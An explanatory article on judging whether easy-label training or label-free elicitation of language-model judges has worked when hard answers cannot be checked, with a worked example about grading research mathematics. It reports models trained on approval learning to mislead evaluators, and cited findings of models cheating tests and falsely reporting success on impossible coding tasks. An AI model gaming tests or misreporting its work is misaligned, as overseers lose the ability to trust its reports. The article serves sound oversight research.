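# How to tell whether easy labels or label-free elicitation worked when hard answers cannot be checked

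## Two ways to specify a concept, and what it means for one to have worked

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Developers use these models, among other things, to judge whether a mathematical solution is correct, a piece of code is malicious, or a claim is true. Someone must first specify the concept, which means getting the model to sort examples by the intended property and not by some other one. The usual way is to have people label a few thousand examples as correct or incorrect, then train the model until its labels match theirs.

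Labelling works as long as the labellers know the answers; otherwise the model learns their mistakes too. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which post was the man's. The annotators were right on 60 percent of the test pairs and 53.8 percent of the pairs meant for teaching the model, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Given correct labels, the model reached 80 percent, so these annotators' labels could only hold it back.

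Training a model on human approval can produce a worse kind of error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used a standard training method that rewards the sort of answers people approve of. They then gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to check a program. On programming, approval rose by 14.3 points while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0 percent of the wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent afterwards. The time limits surely explain part of this. But a research problem can be so hard that an expert with plenty of time is about as badly placed to judge an answer as a hurried reader is on an easier problem, and then more time would not help much.

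### A case to carry through

Suppose an institute must mark each of 1,000 proposed AI-written solutions to research-level mathematics problems as sound or unsound. It has no trusted labels for these, but it does have 2,000 solutions to school-level problems with labels that teachers have checked.

The case is invented, but it is close to a real one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three proofs withdrawn and fourteen repaired within days, which they regard as normal for work at the frontier. They also report that 42 percent of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. These certificates help a great deal, but most of the results lack one. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argues that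 even when a proof has been checked, experts still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians meant to ask.

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, gives an idea of how much work it would take to have experts check the answers. Its second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), needed 30 specialist referees to grade 39 solutions, with two or three referees on each. At two reports per solution, the institute's pile would need 2,000 reports. Better AI systems do not obviously reduce this work. In the third round, the best system solved nine out of ten problems, and First Proof (2026) still used 30 expert reviewers to determine that.

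The errors are also in places where they are easy to miss. The second-round referees reported that the AI solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones. One solution to a probability problem relied on a lemma that it attributed to published work. The lemma did not seem to appear in the cited sources, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. A reader who followed the argument line by line but trusted the citation could easily have accepted the solution.

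Suppose the institute trains a model on its 2,000 school-level solutions. The model may learn the intended concept, "sound", which is the property the institute wants it to judge by. Or it may learn a rival concept, such as "would convince a careful reader", which is a different property that gives the same answers as the intended one on many examples. At school level the two concepts almost always give the same answer, because a careful reader who spends ten minutes on a problem about fractions will find any mistake. The 2,000 labels therefore fit both concepts about equally well. The concepts give different answers on research-level solutions that are polished but unsound, which are the ones the institute most needs to catch.

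Cruder rival concepts, such as length or the use of standard notation, are less worrying because an institute that suspects its model is rewarding length can check the lengths. Persuasiveness is harder to rule out because it follows soundness so closely, and because the people who might notice the difference are themselves careful readers.

### The two routes

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, state the problem in a form simple enough for experiments. They assume that the developer has three things: a hard set, which consists of examples of the real task without labels; an easy set, which consists of examples of a significantly easier task with labels; and a base model, meaning a language model that has learned to predict text and has had no further training to behave as an assistant. Starting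 from a base model keeps out the human judgments that such further training usually brings in. (It does not keep out everything. The text that the model learned from is full of people being convinced by things.)

They also restrict the information a method may use during training. It may not use the proportion of true and false examples in the hard set, other properties by which those examples happen to differ, or whether each example has an objective answer. The institute lacks this information too. For example, it cannot tell in advance whether 50 or 900 of its 1,000 solutions are sound.

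On the easy-label route, which the literature calls easy-to-hard generalization, the developer uses only the easy set. The institute would train the model to tell sound school-level solutions from unsound ones, then run it on the research-level solutions in the hope that it applies the same concept there. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives this hope some support. The study gave the model Llama-2-70b either easy or hard worked examples in its prompt and tested it only on hard questions. On two of the benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, the model did equally well with either kind of example, although on a set of mathematics word problems the easy examples appeared to carry over less well. Their explanation is that the model had already learned the relevant knowledge from its original training text, so a few examples of any difficulty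 were enough for it to use that knowledge. However, the comparison was possible only because the hard questions had known answers.

On the label-free route, also called unsupervised elicitation, the developer uses only the hard set and a description of the task. Wen, Ankner and colleagues reason that base models already represent concepts such as mathematical correctness and truthfulness, so training only has to draw them out. Their method searches for a set of labels for the unlabelled examples that are consistent with one another by the model's own judgment. The attraction for the institute is that the model would work on research-level solutions from the start, without having to generalize from fractions to geometry.

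Both routes need some way of getting a judgment out of the model. One is to ask, and to compare the probability of "True" as the next word with that of "False". Another is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a judgment from the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. In the experiments of Canavan and colleagues, a probe handles each example twice. They append a "yes" or "true" to the example and record the activations φ⁺, then append a "no" or "false" and record φ⁻, and adjust both for the average effect of the added word. The truth score is

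s = w · (φ⁺ − φ⁻),

where w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The formula is the same on either route, and the difference lies in where w comes from. The institute could fit w to its 2,000 labelled school-level solutions or derive it from patterns in the 1,000 unlabelled ones. Canavan and colleagues took their easy labels from a very easy set indeed, statements that one number is larger than another, and applied the resulting probe to tasks as remote as spotting malicious computer commands.

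The concept that label-free elicitation finds depends on salience, which is how readily a model uses a property to sort examples when nothing forces it to use another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues illustrated this with pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. They counted that poem as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Their method did no better than guessing. More searching would not help, because the model's notion of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

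"Sound" is surely not as obscure as that. In the institute's case, the worry is that the model may have both concepts and "convincing" may be the more salient. Easy labels can have the same problem, because they exclude only the concepts that disagree with them on the easy set, and salience may well determine the choice among the rest.

### What "worked" can mean

People who say that a method "worked" may mean that the model applies the intended concept, that it is accurate on the hard set, or that its confidence drops on questions it lacks the information to answer, so that the institute can tell which marks to rely on. A made-up example with five research-level solutions shows that a method can achieve any of these without the others. The scores run from 0 (surely unsound) to 1 (surely sound). Solution 5 depends on an unpublished manuscript that the model has never been given.

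| Solution | Ground truth | Persuasion judge | Error-prone soundness judge | Overconfident soundness judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | sound | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | unsound | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | unsound | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | not knowable from what the model has | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Ground truth here means the correct answers, whether or not anyone can obtain them. On the four solutions that the model could in principle settle, the persuasion judge gets every answer right but uses the wrong concept. The error-prone judge has the right concept but makes a mistake in applying it, misreading a step in solution 2. The overconfident judge has the right concept and gets all four right, but it is as confident about solution 5 as about solution 1.

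A common measure of accuracy in this literature is AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table has two sound and two unsound solutions, which make four pairs of one sound and one unsound solution. The persuasion judge and the overconfident judge both rank all four pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 1 and the measure cannot distinguish them. The error-prone judge puts solution 4 above solution 2, so it ranks only three pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 0.75. Anyone choosing between the persuasion judge and the error-prone judge by AUROC would therefore choose the persuasion judge.

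Choosing the persuasion judge would do no harm for these four solutions. But it scored perfectly only because neither unsound solution happened to be well written, and that may not stay true. If anyone, including the institute, uses the judge as a reward to train the systems that write the solutions, those systems will tend to produce more of whatever it rewards. Roughly the same thing happened to the human evaluators in the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. A judge's accuracy on one set of solutions carries over reliably to the next only if it is judging by the right concept.

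AUROC is equally uninformative about solution 5. To test confidence, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with political claims that have no objective answer, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method should give the mathematics extreme scores and the politics middling ones. They measured this by

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

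where G is the set of scores on the mathematics, X is an equal mixture of the mathematics scores and the political ones, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The value approaches 1 when the political scores all cluster around the average mathematics score, and it equals 0.5 when the method spreads its scores over both kinds of claim in the same way. One of their prompting methods ranked the mathematics well and was still overconfident about the politics; Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain that it had come to mark every politically liberal answer as correct.

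### What evidence remains, and why failure can be silent

Without the ground truth, the institute can't check any of this directly, but it can gather four kinds of evidence. It can set aside some of the labelled school-level solutions and measure the model's accuracy on those. It can check whether the model's judgments are consistent, such as whether it ever accepts both a claim and its negation. It can run both routes and see how often they agree about the research-level solutions. And it can verify parts of a solution, such as a calculation or a citation, when nobody can verify the whole.

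All four are indirect because the methods are meant for tasks without trusted labels. Canavan and colleagues point out that label-free methods are most useful where labels for the task itself do not exist, which is also where nobody can score them. Much the same holds for the easy-label route, since an institute with trusted labels for its hard solutions would have trained on those. A method can therefore fail without anyone noticing. The persuasion judge and a good soundness judge would each produce 1,000 scores, and the institute could not tell from the scores which judge they came from.

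In mathematics, a failure may not go unnoticed for long. The problems with the proofs OpenAI withdrew came to light within days, while many mathematicians were watching. Canavan and colleagues have in mind applications without that scrutiny, such as using a model to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the model reports no violations, people can't tell whether there were none or it missed them all.

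Good results on standard benchmarks offer limited reassurance, partly because benchmarks tend to be tidier than real tasks, and partly because researchers who have an answer key also use it in small ways while setting up their methods. For example, a label-free probe separates examples into two groups without showing which group is the true one. Canavan and colleagues chose whichever direction gave the higher AUROC, which requires the answers. This is reasonable for a research comparison, but the institute could not do it, and a probe pointing the wrong way would turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. The institute could use its school-level labels to set the direction instead, but only if the probe tracks the same property on school-level solutions as on research-level ones, which is what is in doubt.

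## Accuracy on held-out easy examples

The cheapest evidence comes from a test on easy examples that the model did not see in training. The institute splits its 2,000 labelled school-level solutions at random, trains the model on 1,000 of them and holds out the rest. Suppose the model marks 950 of the 1,000 held-out solutions correctly. Its measured accuracy p is 0.95, and the usual 95 percent margin of error is

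1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. If the teachers' labels are right, the institute can be fairly confident that the model would correctly mark between 93.6 and 96.4 percent of similar school-level solutions. With 10,000 held-out solutions the margin would shrink to 0.4 points, but it would still be a margin around accuracy on school-level work. The formula assumes random draws from the population one wants to know about, and the research-level solutions belong to a different one.

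### A tie that more data cannot break

Suppose "sound" and "would convince a careful reader" give the same answer on every school-level solution, but on only 700 of the 1,000 research-level ones. A model that applied the rival concept flawlessly would be 70 percent accurate on the research-level set. On school-level solutions, its answers would be identical to those of a flawless soundness judge, so the two would get the same score on any held-out set, however large. In terms of probability, the ratio

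P(test result | model judges by soundness) / P(test result | model judges by persuasiveness)

equals 1, and the institute should think the two concepts exactly as likely, relative to each other, as it did before the test.

Real concepts rarely match this perfectly, but a near match is almost as bad. If the two disagreed on one school-level solution in 1,000, a held-out set of 1,000 would contain no disagreements about 37 percent of the time. If it contained one or two, they would be hard to distinguish from the model's 50 ordinary mistakes.

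Persuasiveness is also especially hard to tell apart from soundness. On school-level problems, the two concepts disagree when a solution is unsound but convinces a careful reader. The teachers who wrote the labels are careful readers, so they would probably have labelled such a solution sound. The persuasion judge would then be marked right and the soundness judge wrong. Teachers could avoid this by planting an error in a sound solution, since they would know the right label without having to find the mistake. But careful readers would have to miss the planted error, and it is hard to create such an error in a problem about fractions.

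When the rival is cruder, researchers can control whether it agrees with the label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) did this by giving text classifiers a misleading cue. An ordinarily trained classifier was 87.0 percent accurate when the cue agreed with the label and 57.4 percent accurate when it contradicted the label. A second classifier, trained by a method meant to discourage such shortcuts, was 72.6 and 67.1 percent accurate in the same two cases. Someone who tested only on examples where the cue agreed with the label would have picked the first classifier.

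### The argument from easy to hard

People who treat a good score on easy examples as evidence about hard ones are relying on an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. The model is about 95 percent accurate on school-level solutions.
2. It is that accurate because it judges by soundness.
3. It also judges by soundness on research-level solutions, including those that no person can check.
4. It knows enough mathematics to recognize soundness there.

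Therefore, the model is accurate on research-level solutions.

The held-out test supports only the first premise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, divide the problem differently. They ask first whether performance on an easy training task indicates performance on the real one, and second whether performance on either task holds up when the model moves from training into use. They worry less about the second question, because developers can keep training on data from actual use. They see no way to measure the link between the easy task and the real one directly unless someone can evaluate the real task.

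The assumption that nothing changes where people can no longer check answers deserves more attention than it usually gets. A fair argument for it is that whether people can check a proof is a fact about people, so a model has no obvious reason to treat the proofs they can check differently from the ones they can't. But a model that judged all proofs the same way, by how persuasive they are, would be accurate on the proofs people can check and unreliable on the rest.

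A model's behaviour sometimes changes when a task gets too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. These models were producing work, not judging it, so the figures do not transfer directly to the institute's judge. But they weaken the assumption that a model that behaves well on feasible tasks will also behave well on infeasible ones.

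### Difficulty ladders

An evaluator can test part of the argument by treating some checkable examples as if they were hard. If problems are graded from level 1 to level 5, the evaluator trains the model on levels 1 to 3, then tests it on level 4 and then level 5. This method, called a difficulty ladder, improves on a single held-out set because the model has to apply its concept to harder problems than those it was trained on.

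Extending the accuracy trend to research mathematics requires assuming both how many levels away it is and that accuracy falls in a straight line. Suppose the institute's model scores 94 percent at level 3, 91 at level 4 and 88 at level 5. At that rate of decline, it would score 82 percent on research mathematics if that is two levels further up, and 58 percent if it is ten. Nobody knows how many levels away it is, or whether the distance can be measured in the same levels, since a research problem may need ideas that no school problem needs.

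Extrapolating accuracy from easier examples to harder ones can fail within a few steps. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained a language model on Rubik's Cube puzzles that were one turn away from solved, then tested it on harder ones. It solved 33 percent of two-turn puzzles and 31 percent of three-turn puzzles. At four turns it solved 13 percent, whereas extending the earlier trend would have given about 29 percent. At five turns it solved 12 percent, so the decline had nearly stopped again.

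Probe performance can also drop abruptly as tasks get harder. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes transferred well among three simple kinds of factual task but poorly from those to three harder kinds. The researchers varied the number of cities listed in one of the harder tasks to find out what made it difficult. Performance dropped once the list reached three cities and barely dropped further at four or five.

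If people supply the labels, the test includes only difficulty levels that people can check. The sound answers may also be the convincing ones at every such level, so a model that judges only how convincing an answer is could also produce a flat accuracy trend. Choosing a different curve would not fix this. Including a level where careful readers are misled requires labels from another source, as in the rehearsals on stand-in tasks discussed in a later section.

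### How well easy training has transferred

The historical case for optimism rests largely on two studies from early 2024. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* went beyond its comparison of easy and hard prompts and measured how much of the benefit of hard labels one can get from easy ones:

share recovered = (E − U) / (H − U).

U, E and H are the accuracy on hard questions with no labelled examples, easy labelled examples and hard labelled examples, respectively. If U is 50 percent, E is 58 percent and H is 60 percent, the easy labels recover 80 percent of the benefit of hard labels. Across four sets of questions and seven measures of difficulty, this share was usually between 70 and 100 percent. It was lower when the gap in difficulty between the easy and hard questions was very wide. On college-level science and mathematics, 8th-grade questions recovered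 74 percent and 3rd-grade questions recovered 57 percent.

That is still a remarkable result for 3rd-grade questions, but it is a share of an improvement. In the made-up example above, the model recovers 80 percent of the benefit and still gets 42 percent of hard questions wrong. The study also lists as limitations that its results may not extend to problems such as unsolved scientific questions, and that the models may have seen some of the test questions in their original training text.

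The other study, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024), is closer to the institute's problem because it trained judges as well as solvers. It used MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues trained a judge to score the steps of solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, then used its scores on problems of all levels, either to choose among a solver's answers or as a reward for training the solver further. Choosing among 1,024 answers per problem gave their larger solver an accuracy of 52.5 percent on 500 test problems. They concluded that judges carry over to harder problems better than solvers do, which is encouraging for an institute that wants a judge.

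Further training with the judge's scores raised the smaller solver's overall accuracy from 28.8 to 34.0 percent, slightly above the 33.0 percent of an earlier system that had learned from all five levels. But most of the gain was on easy problems. Accuracy rose from 44.1 to 53.8 percent on levels 1 to 3, and only from 14.9 to 16.0 percent on levels 4 and 5. These percentages imply that about 262 of the 500 problems were hard, so the solver gained roughly 23 easy problems and three hard ones. A different training method raised accuracy on the easy levels to 49.6 percent but lowered it on the hard levels to 10.7 percent, a loss of about eleven problems that may be partly chance. Someone who could check only the easy levels would have seen just the 5.5-point gain. Sun and colleagues also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 further problems from all five levels, which the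 institute could not do without answers to hard problems.

In their programming experiment, a judge trained only on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs. Compared with taking a single program from the larger solver, this raised average accuracy by 12.0 points on introductory problems, 6.4 on interview problems and 1.5 on competition problems. The judge may not be the reason the gain shrinks, since no judge can pick a correct program when the solver has not written one.

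Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured transfer on a much finer scale and got worse results. They took difficulty from the records of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. They sorted each benchmark into ten equal bins, trained seven models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring bins. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and with large gaps the trained model sometimes did worse than it had before training. On one benchmark, models trained on the easiest tenth of the questions did well nearby and deteriorated quickly in the harder half.

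The disagreement is partly about what "hard" means. The 2024 studies relied mostly on human measures such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that such measures often have little to do with what is hard for models. For example, the number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. A set of questions that people find hard may therefore include many that are easy for a model, which would make the transfer results look better than they should. Both meanings matter to the institute, because it cannot label its research-level solutions when people find them hard, and those solutions are presumably hard for the model as well.

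The two designs also measure results differently. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions and measured improvement over the models' unaided performance. Where the improvement was close to zero, as on the science benchmark ARC, the models may have had little room to improve. Limited room to improve does not explain why training on distant bins made some models worse.

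Results from 2026 are also mixed. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training on easy tasks in a simulated online shop raised a model's performance on hard tasks in the same shop by 60.1 points. *POPE* (2026) trained a model on 256 easy and 256 hard problems together and found no meaningful transfer from the easy ones. Adding the easy problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but performance levelled off lower than when the model trained on the hard problems alone. The two results differ possibly because a hard shopping task mostly needs more of the same actions, while a hard reasoning problem may need a step that the easy problems never require. If so, research mathematics seems closer to the hard reasoning problems.

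Both of those experiments measured how well models solve problems, and results are also mixed for probes, which judge answers instead. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that probes trained only on easy examples performed slightly worse on hard ones than probes without that restriction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements outperformed probes trained on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, when both were tested on MMLU. But a survey of related work in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still describes moving truth probes between datasets as challenging. As of late 2026, it is reasonable to expect some transfer across a modest gap between similar tasks, but there is no basis for treating the institute's 95 percent as even a rough estimate of accuracy on research-level solutions.

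### Models that tie on the test and differ afterwards

A model may transfer badly because it lacks the ability to do better, or because training happened to select the wrong one of several available concepts. The second explanation seems to fit some failures of truth probes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples of the kind it had trained on. Yet a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on more ordinary kinds of truth and falsehood, so it usually ranked falsehoods above truths. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, which shows that the model contained a usable direction that the narrower training had not selected.

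D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

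The fall in the average is unsurprising, since pixelation makes the task harder for every copy. The spread is more worrying, because it means that something important about each copy depended on the random seed rather than on the ordinary pictures. Similarly, ten copies of a medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed more on a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical patterns of confidence on the four familiar camera types but clearly different patterns on the new one.

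The institute can use this method because comparing copies of a judge takes no labels. It could train ten judges on the same school-level solutions with different seeds and measure how often they disagree about research-level ones. In the study by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of classifiers disagreed on 16.0 percent of ordinary test pictures and on 50.9 percent of pictures showing objects in less usual settings. Widespread disagreement among the ten judges would be a clear warning that the easy labels had not determined how to mark research-level work. Close agreement would be weaker evidence that they had, since all ten judges might have learned to mark solutions by how persuasive they are.

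Held-out accuracy is still a sensible way to choose between models when nothing better is available, because models that are more accurate before a change in the data are usually more accurate after it. But Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this relation can reverse when some labels are wrong and the data contain many irrelevant features. Roughly, a model can fit the wrong labels by relying on those features, which makes it less accurate when the features change. This gives the institute a good reason to check its teachers' labels twice.

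### What the score is worth on each route

When a model is trained on easy labels, the held-out solutions come from the same source as the training solutions. Training has already pushed the model towards whatever fits the school-level labels, so we would expect a high score whether it learned to judge how sound a solution is or how persuasive it is. A low score is more informative, because a model that fails on fractions after training on fractions has probably not learned to judge soundness.

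The same labels are more informative about a label-free model, provided they played no part in producing it. Suppose the institute thinks its label-free model has a 40 percent chance of judging by soundness, 30 percent by persuasiveness, and 30 percent by something irrelevant, such as neat typesetting. A model that judged by typesetting would almost never score 95 percent on the school-level solutions, so a score that high would raise the chance of soundness to about 57 percent and the chance of persuasiveness to about 43. This is a useful gain, although the ratio between the two is still four to three. Easy-label training would already have excluded typesetting, so the institute would start at 57 and 43 percent, and the test would not change those figures.

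This advantage disappears if the institute uses the easy labels to set up the label-free method. Canavan and colleagues tried a hybrid that does so openly. It combines many candidate probes, obtained without labels, and gives each a weight proportional to

e^((AUROC on the easy set − 0.5) / 0.1).

A probe with an easy-set AUROC of 0.95 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe with 0.55. The hybrid is a sensible way to discard irrelevant probes, but it gives equal weight to two probes that both score 0.95, even if one tracks soundness and the other persuasiveness. Once the labels have been used to weight the probes, a high easy-set score is partly a result of that selection. The institute could hold back some labels for a final test to get an unbiased estimate of easy accuracy, but this would not restore the independent check, because the selection has already favoured any concept that does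 well on easy examples.

Less visible choices have the same effect. If the institute tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that does best on school-level solutions, it has used the labels for tuning. It has also done so if it uses them to choose which layer of the network to read, or which end of a probe's scale means "sound".

The choice of model to test also matters. The institute could run the label-free method afresh on unlabelled school-level solutions and compare the result with the teachers' labels, but which property is most salient depends on the examples. Mistakes in school-level work are often glaring, so soundness may well be the property that most clearly divides the solutions. Among research-level solutions, where mistakes are subtle, polish or subject area may divide them more clearly. A good result would show that the method picks out soundness among school-level solutions,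 but the judge that marks the research-level ones might still be sorting them by something else.

The better test is to run the judge obtained from the research-level solutions, unchanged, on the school-level ones. Even then a failure is not conclusive, because a judge that learned from research papers might reject a pupil's correct but informal working for lacking a formal justification at every step. Before discarding the judge, the institute should look at which school-level solutions it got wrong, since teachers can check solutions at this level.

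## Consistency checks and why passing them proves little

Unlike an accuracy test, a consistency check can use the research-level solutions. The institute might ask its judge whether a solution is sound and, separately, whether the same solution contains a fatal error. If the judge answers yes both times, at least one answer is wrong, and the institute can tell this without labels or an understanding of the mathematics.

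If the judge never contradicts itself, the institute learns much less than it would from a contradiction, because a judge can be consistently wrong. Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that the annotators who did little better than guessing on the blog posts never contradicted themselves.

### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write such checks as rules of the form

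P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …),

where the x's are questions, the y's are their correct answers, and P and Q are conditions that a person can verify. For example, if two questions are negations of each other (P), the correct probabilities for them must add up to one (Q). The tester does not need to know the y's. When a model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, although the rule does not show which.

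Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring it makes no difference to who should win. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. An amateur who could not improve on any of Leela's moves can therefore still tell that some of its evaluations are wrong.

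How many contradictions a tester finds depends on how hard the tester looks and which rule is tested. An evolutionary search for chess positions that provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for forecasts, it seriously broke the negation rule on 10.9 percent of question pairs and gave seriously different answers to rewordings of 12.5 percent of questions. But it failed on 58.8 percent of the sets that tested Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the percentages themselves matter little now, but the gap between them still illustrates how a model can look coherent because the check was easy.

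The institute can use contradictions to calculate a minimum number of errors. "This solution is sound" and "this solution contains a fatal error" are a complement pair, which means exactly one of them is true. If the judge gives both claims the same answer for 60 of the 1,000 solutions, then at least 60 of its 2,000 answers are wrong. Contradictions don't give a maximum, because a judge that got every answer wrong would never contradict itself. A later section explains what else can be inferred from contradictions that two methods share.

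### Which concepts pass which checks

Passing a check is evidence for the intended concept only if a rival concept would probably have failed it. The table applies this criterion to four checks the institute could run. Fluri and colleagues used negation and paraphrase, and Wen and colleagues used swapped order and mutually exclusive answers.

| Check | Rule | Would a judge of persuasiveness pass? |
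|---|---|---|
| Negation | A solution is either sound or fatally flawed, never both | Yes, if it takes "flawed" to mean "would not convince a careful reader" |
| Swapped order | "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a solution without touching the mathematics leaves it as sound as before | Perhaps not, if the rewording is clumsy |
| Mutually exclusive answers | Two solutions that give different values for the same quantity cannot both be sound | Perhaps not, since both may be convincing |

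Negation and swapped-order checks are almost useless for telling a judge of correctness from a judge of persuasiveness. Passing the other two checks is stronger evidence than this section's title suggests. Suppose the institute has 40 pairs of solutions with incompatible answers, and a judge of persuasiveness would accept both solutions in a quarter of such pairs. The chance that it would never accept both solutions in any of the 40 pairs is 0.75⁴⁰, or about one in 100,000. If the institute's judge never did so, and had not been trained to avoid such contradictions, the institute could reasonably stop worrying about this kind of persuasiveness.

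The institute would then have to worry about a slightly different kind of judge, one that marks solutions by what a careful reader would believe after comparing all of them. That reader would never accept two incompatible answers and would see through a clumsy rewording, so the judge would pass all four checks. But many of the institute's solutions have no competitor, and the judge would still accept any of those that were polished but unsound.

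Tests on newer models show that consistency checks help identify wrong answers but miss some of them. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put financial questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and varied each question in up to ten ways, including rewording it, negating it and reordering the options. They scored each answer's consistency from 0 to 1. Their counts imply that 5.8 percent of answers scoring at least 0.8 were wrong, compared with 33.7 percent of the rest. Inconsistent answers are therefore good candidates for expert review.

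But so many answers were consistent that they included 60 percent of all the wrong ones. For 77.7 percent of these consistent wrong answers, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, since raising it from 0.5 to perfect consistency only reduced consistently wrong answers from 7.2 percent to 5.05 percent of all answers.

### Contrast-consistent search

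Some label-free methods use consistency as the thing to train for. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on the kind of paired texts described earlier, one ending in "yes" (x⁺) and the other in "no" (x⁻). The probe gives each text a probability of being true. Training minimizes the average, over all the pairs, of

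L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the other term penalizes a pair in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.49 + 0.64. The formula does not use the correct answer. Burns and colleagues relied on the idea that few features in a language model other than truth would be consistent in this way.

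Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can be. Take a property that has nothing to do with truth, such as whether the question has an even number of words, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Now consider a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0,

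because either h or 1 − h is always zero. This probe only counts words, and no probe can have a lower loss.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any probe's answers can be changed at will without changing its loss. Replacing both of a question's probabilities with one minus themselves reverses the answer, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9. The bracket changes sign, so its square stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same in the symmetrical version they used, which treats probabilities near one like probabilities near zero. A probe for truth can therefore have exactly the same loss as a probe for anything else.

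Farquhar and colleagues point out a limit to these proofs. A real probe is a simple function of the model's activations, so it may be unable to represent an arbitrary property. Even if it can, training may not find that property, and experiments are needed to determine what training does find.

In one experiment, "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. CCS probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla then classified the reviews no better than chance, but many of them could tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two simpler label-free methods, which look for the main direction of variation or for two clusters, failed in the same way.

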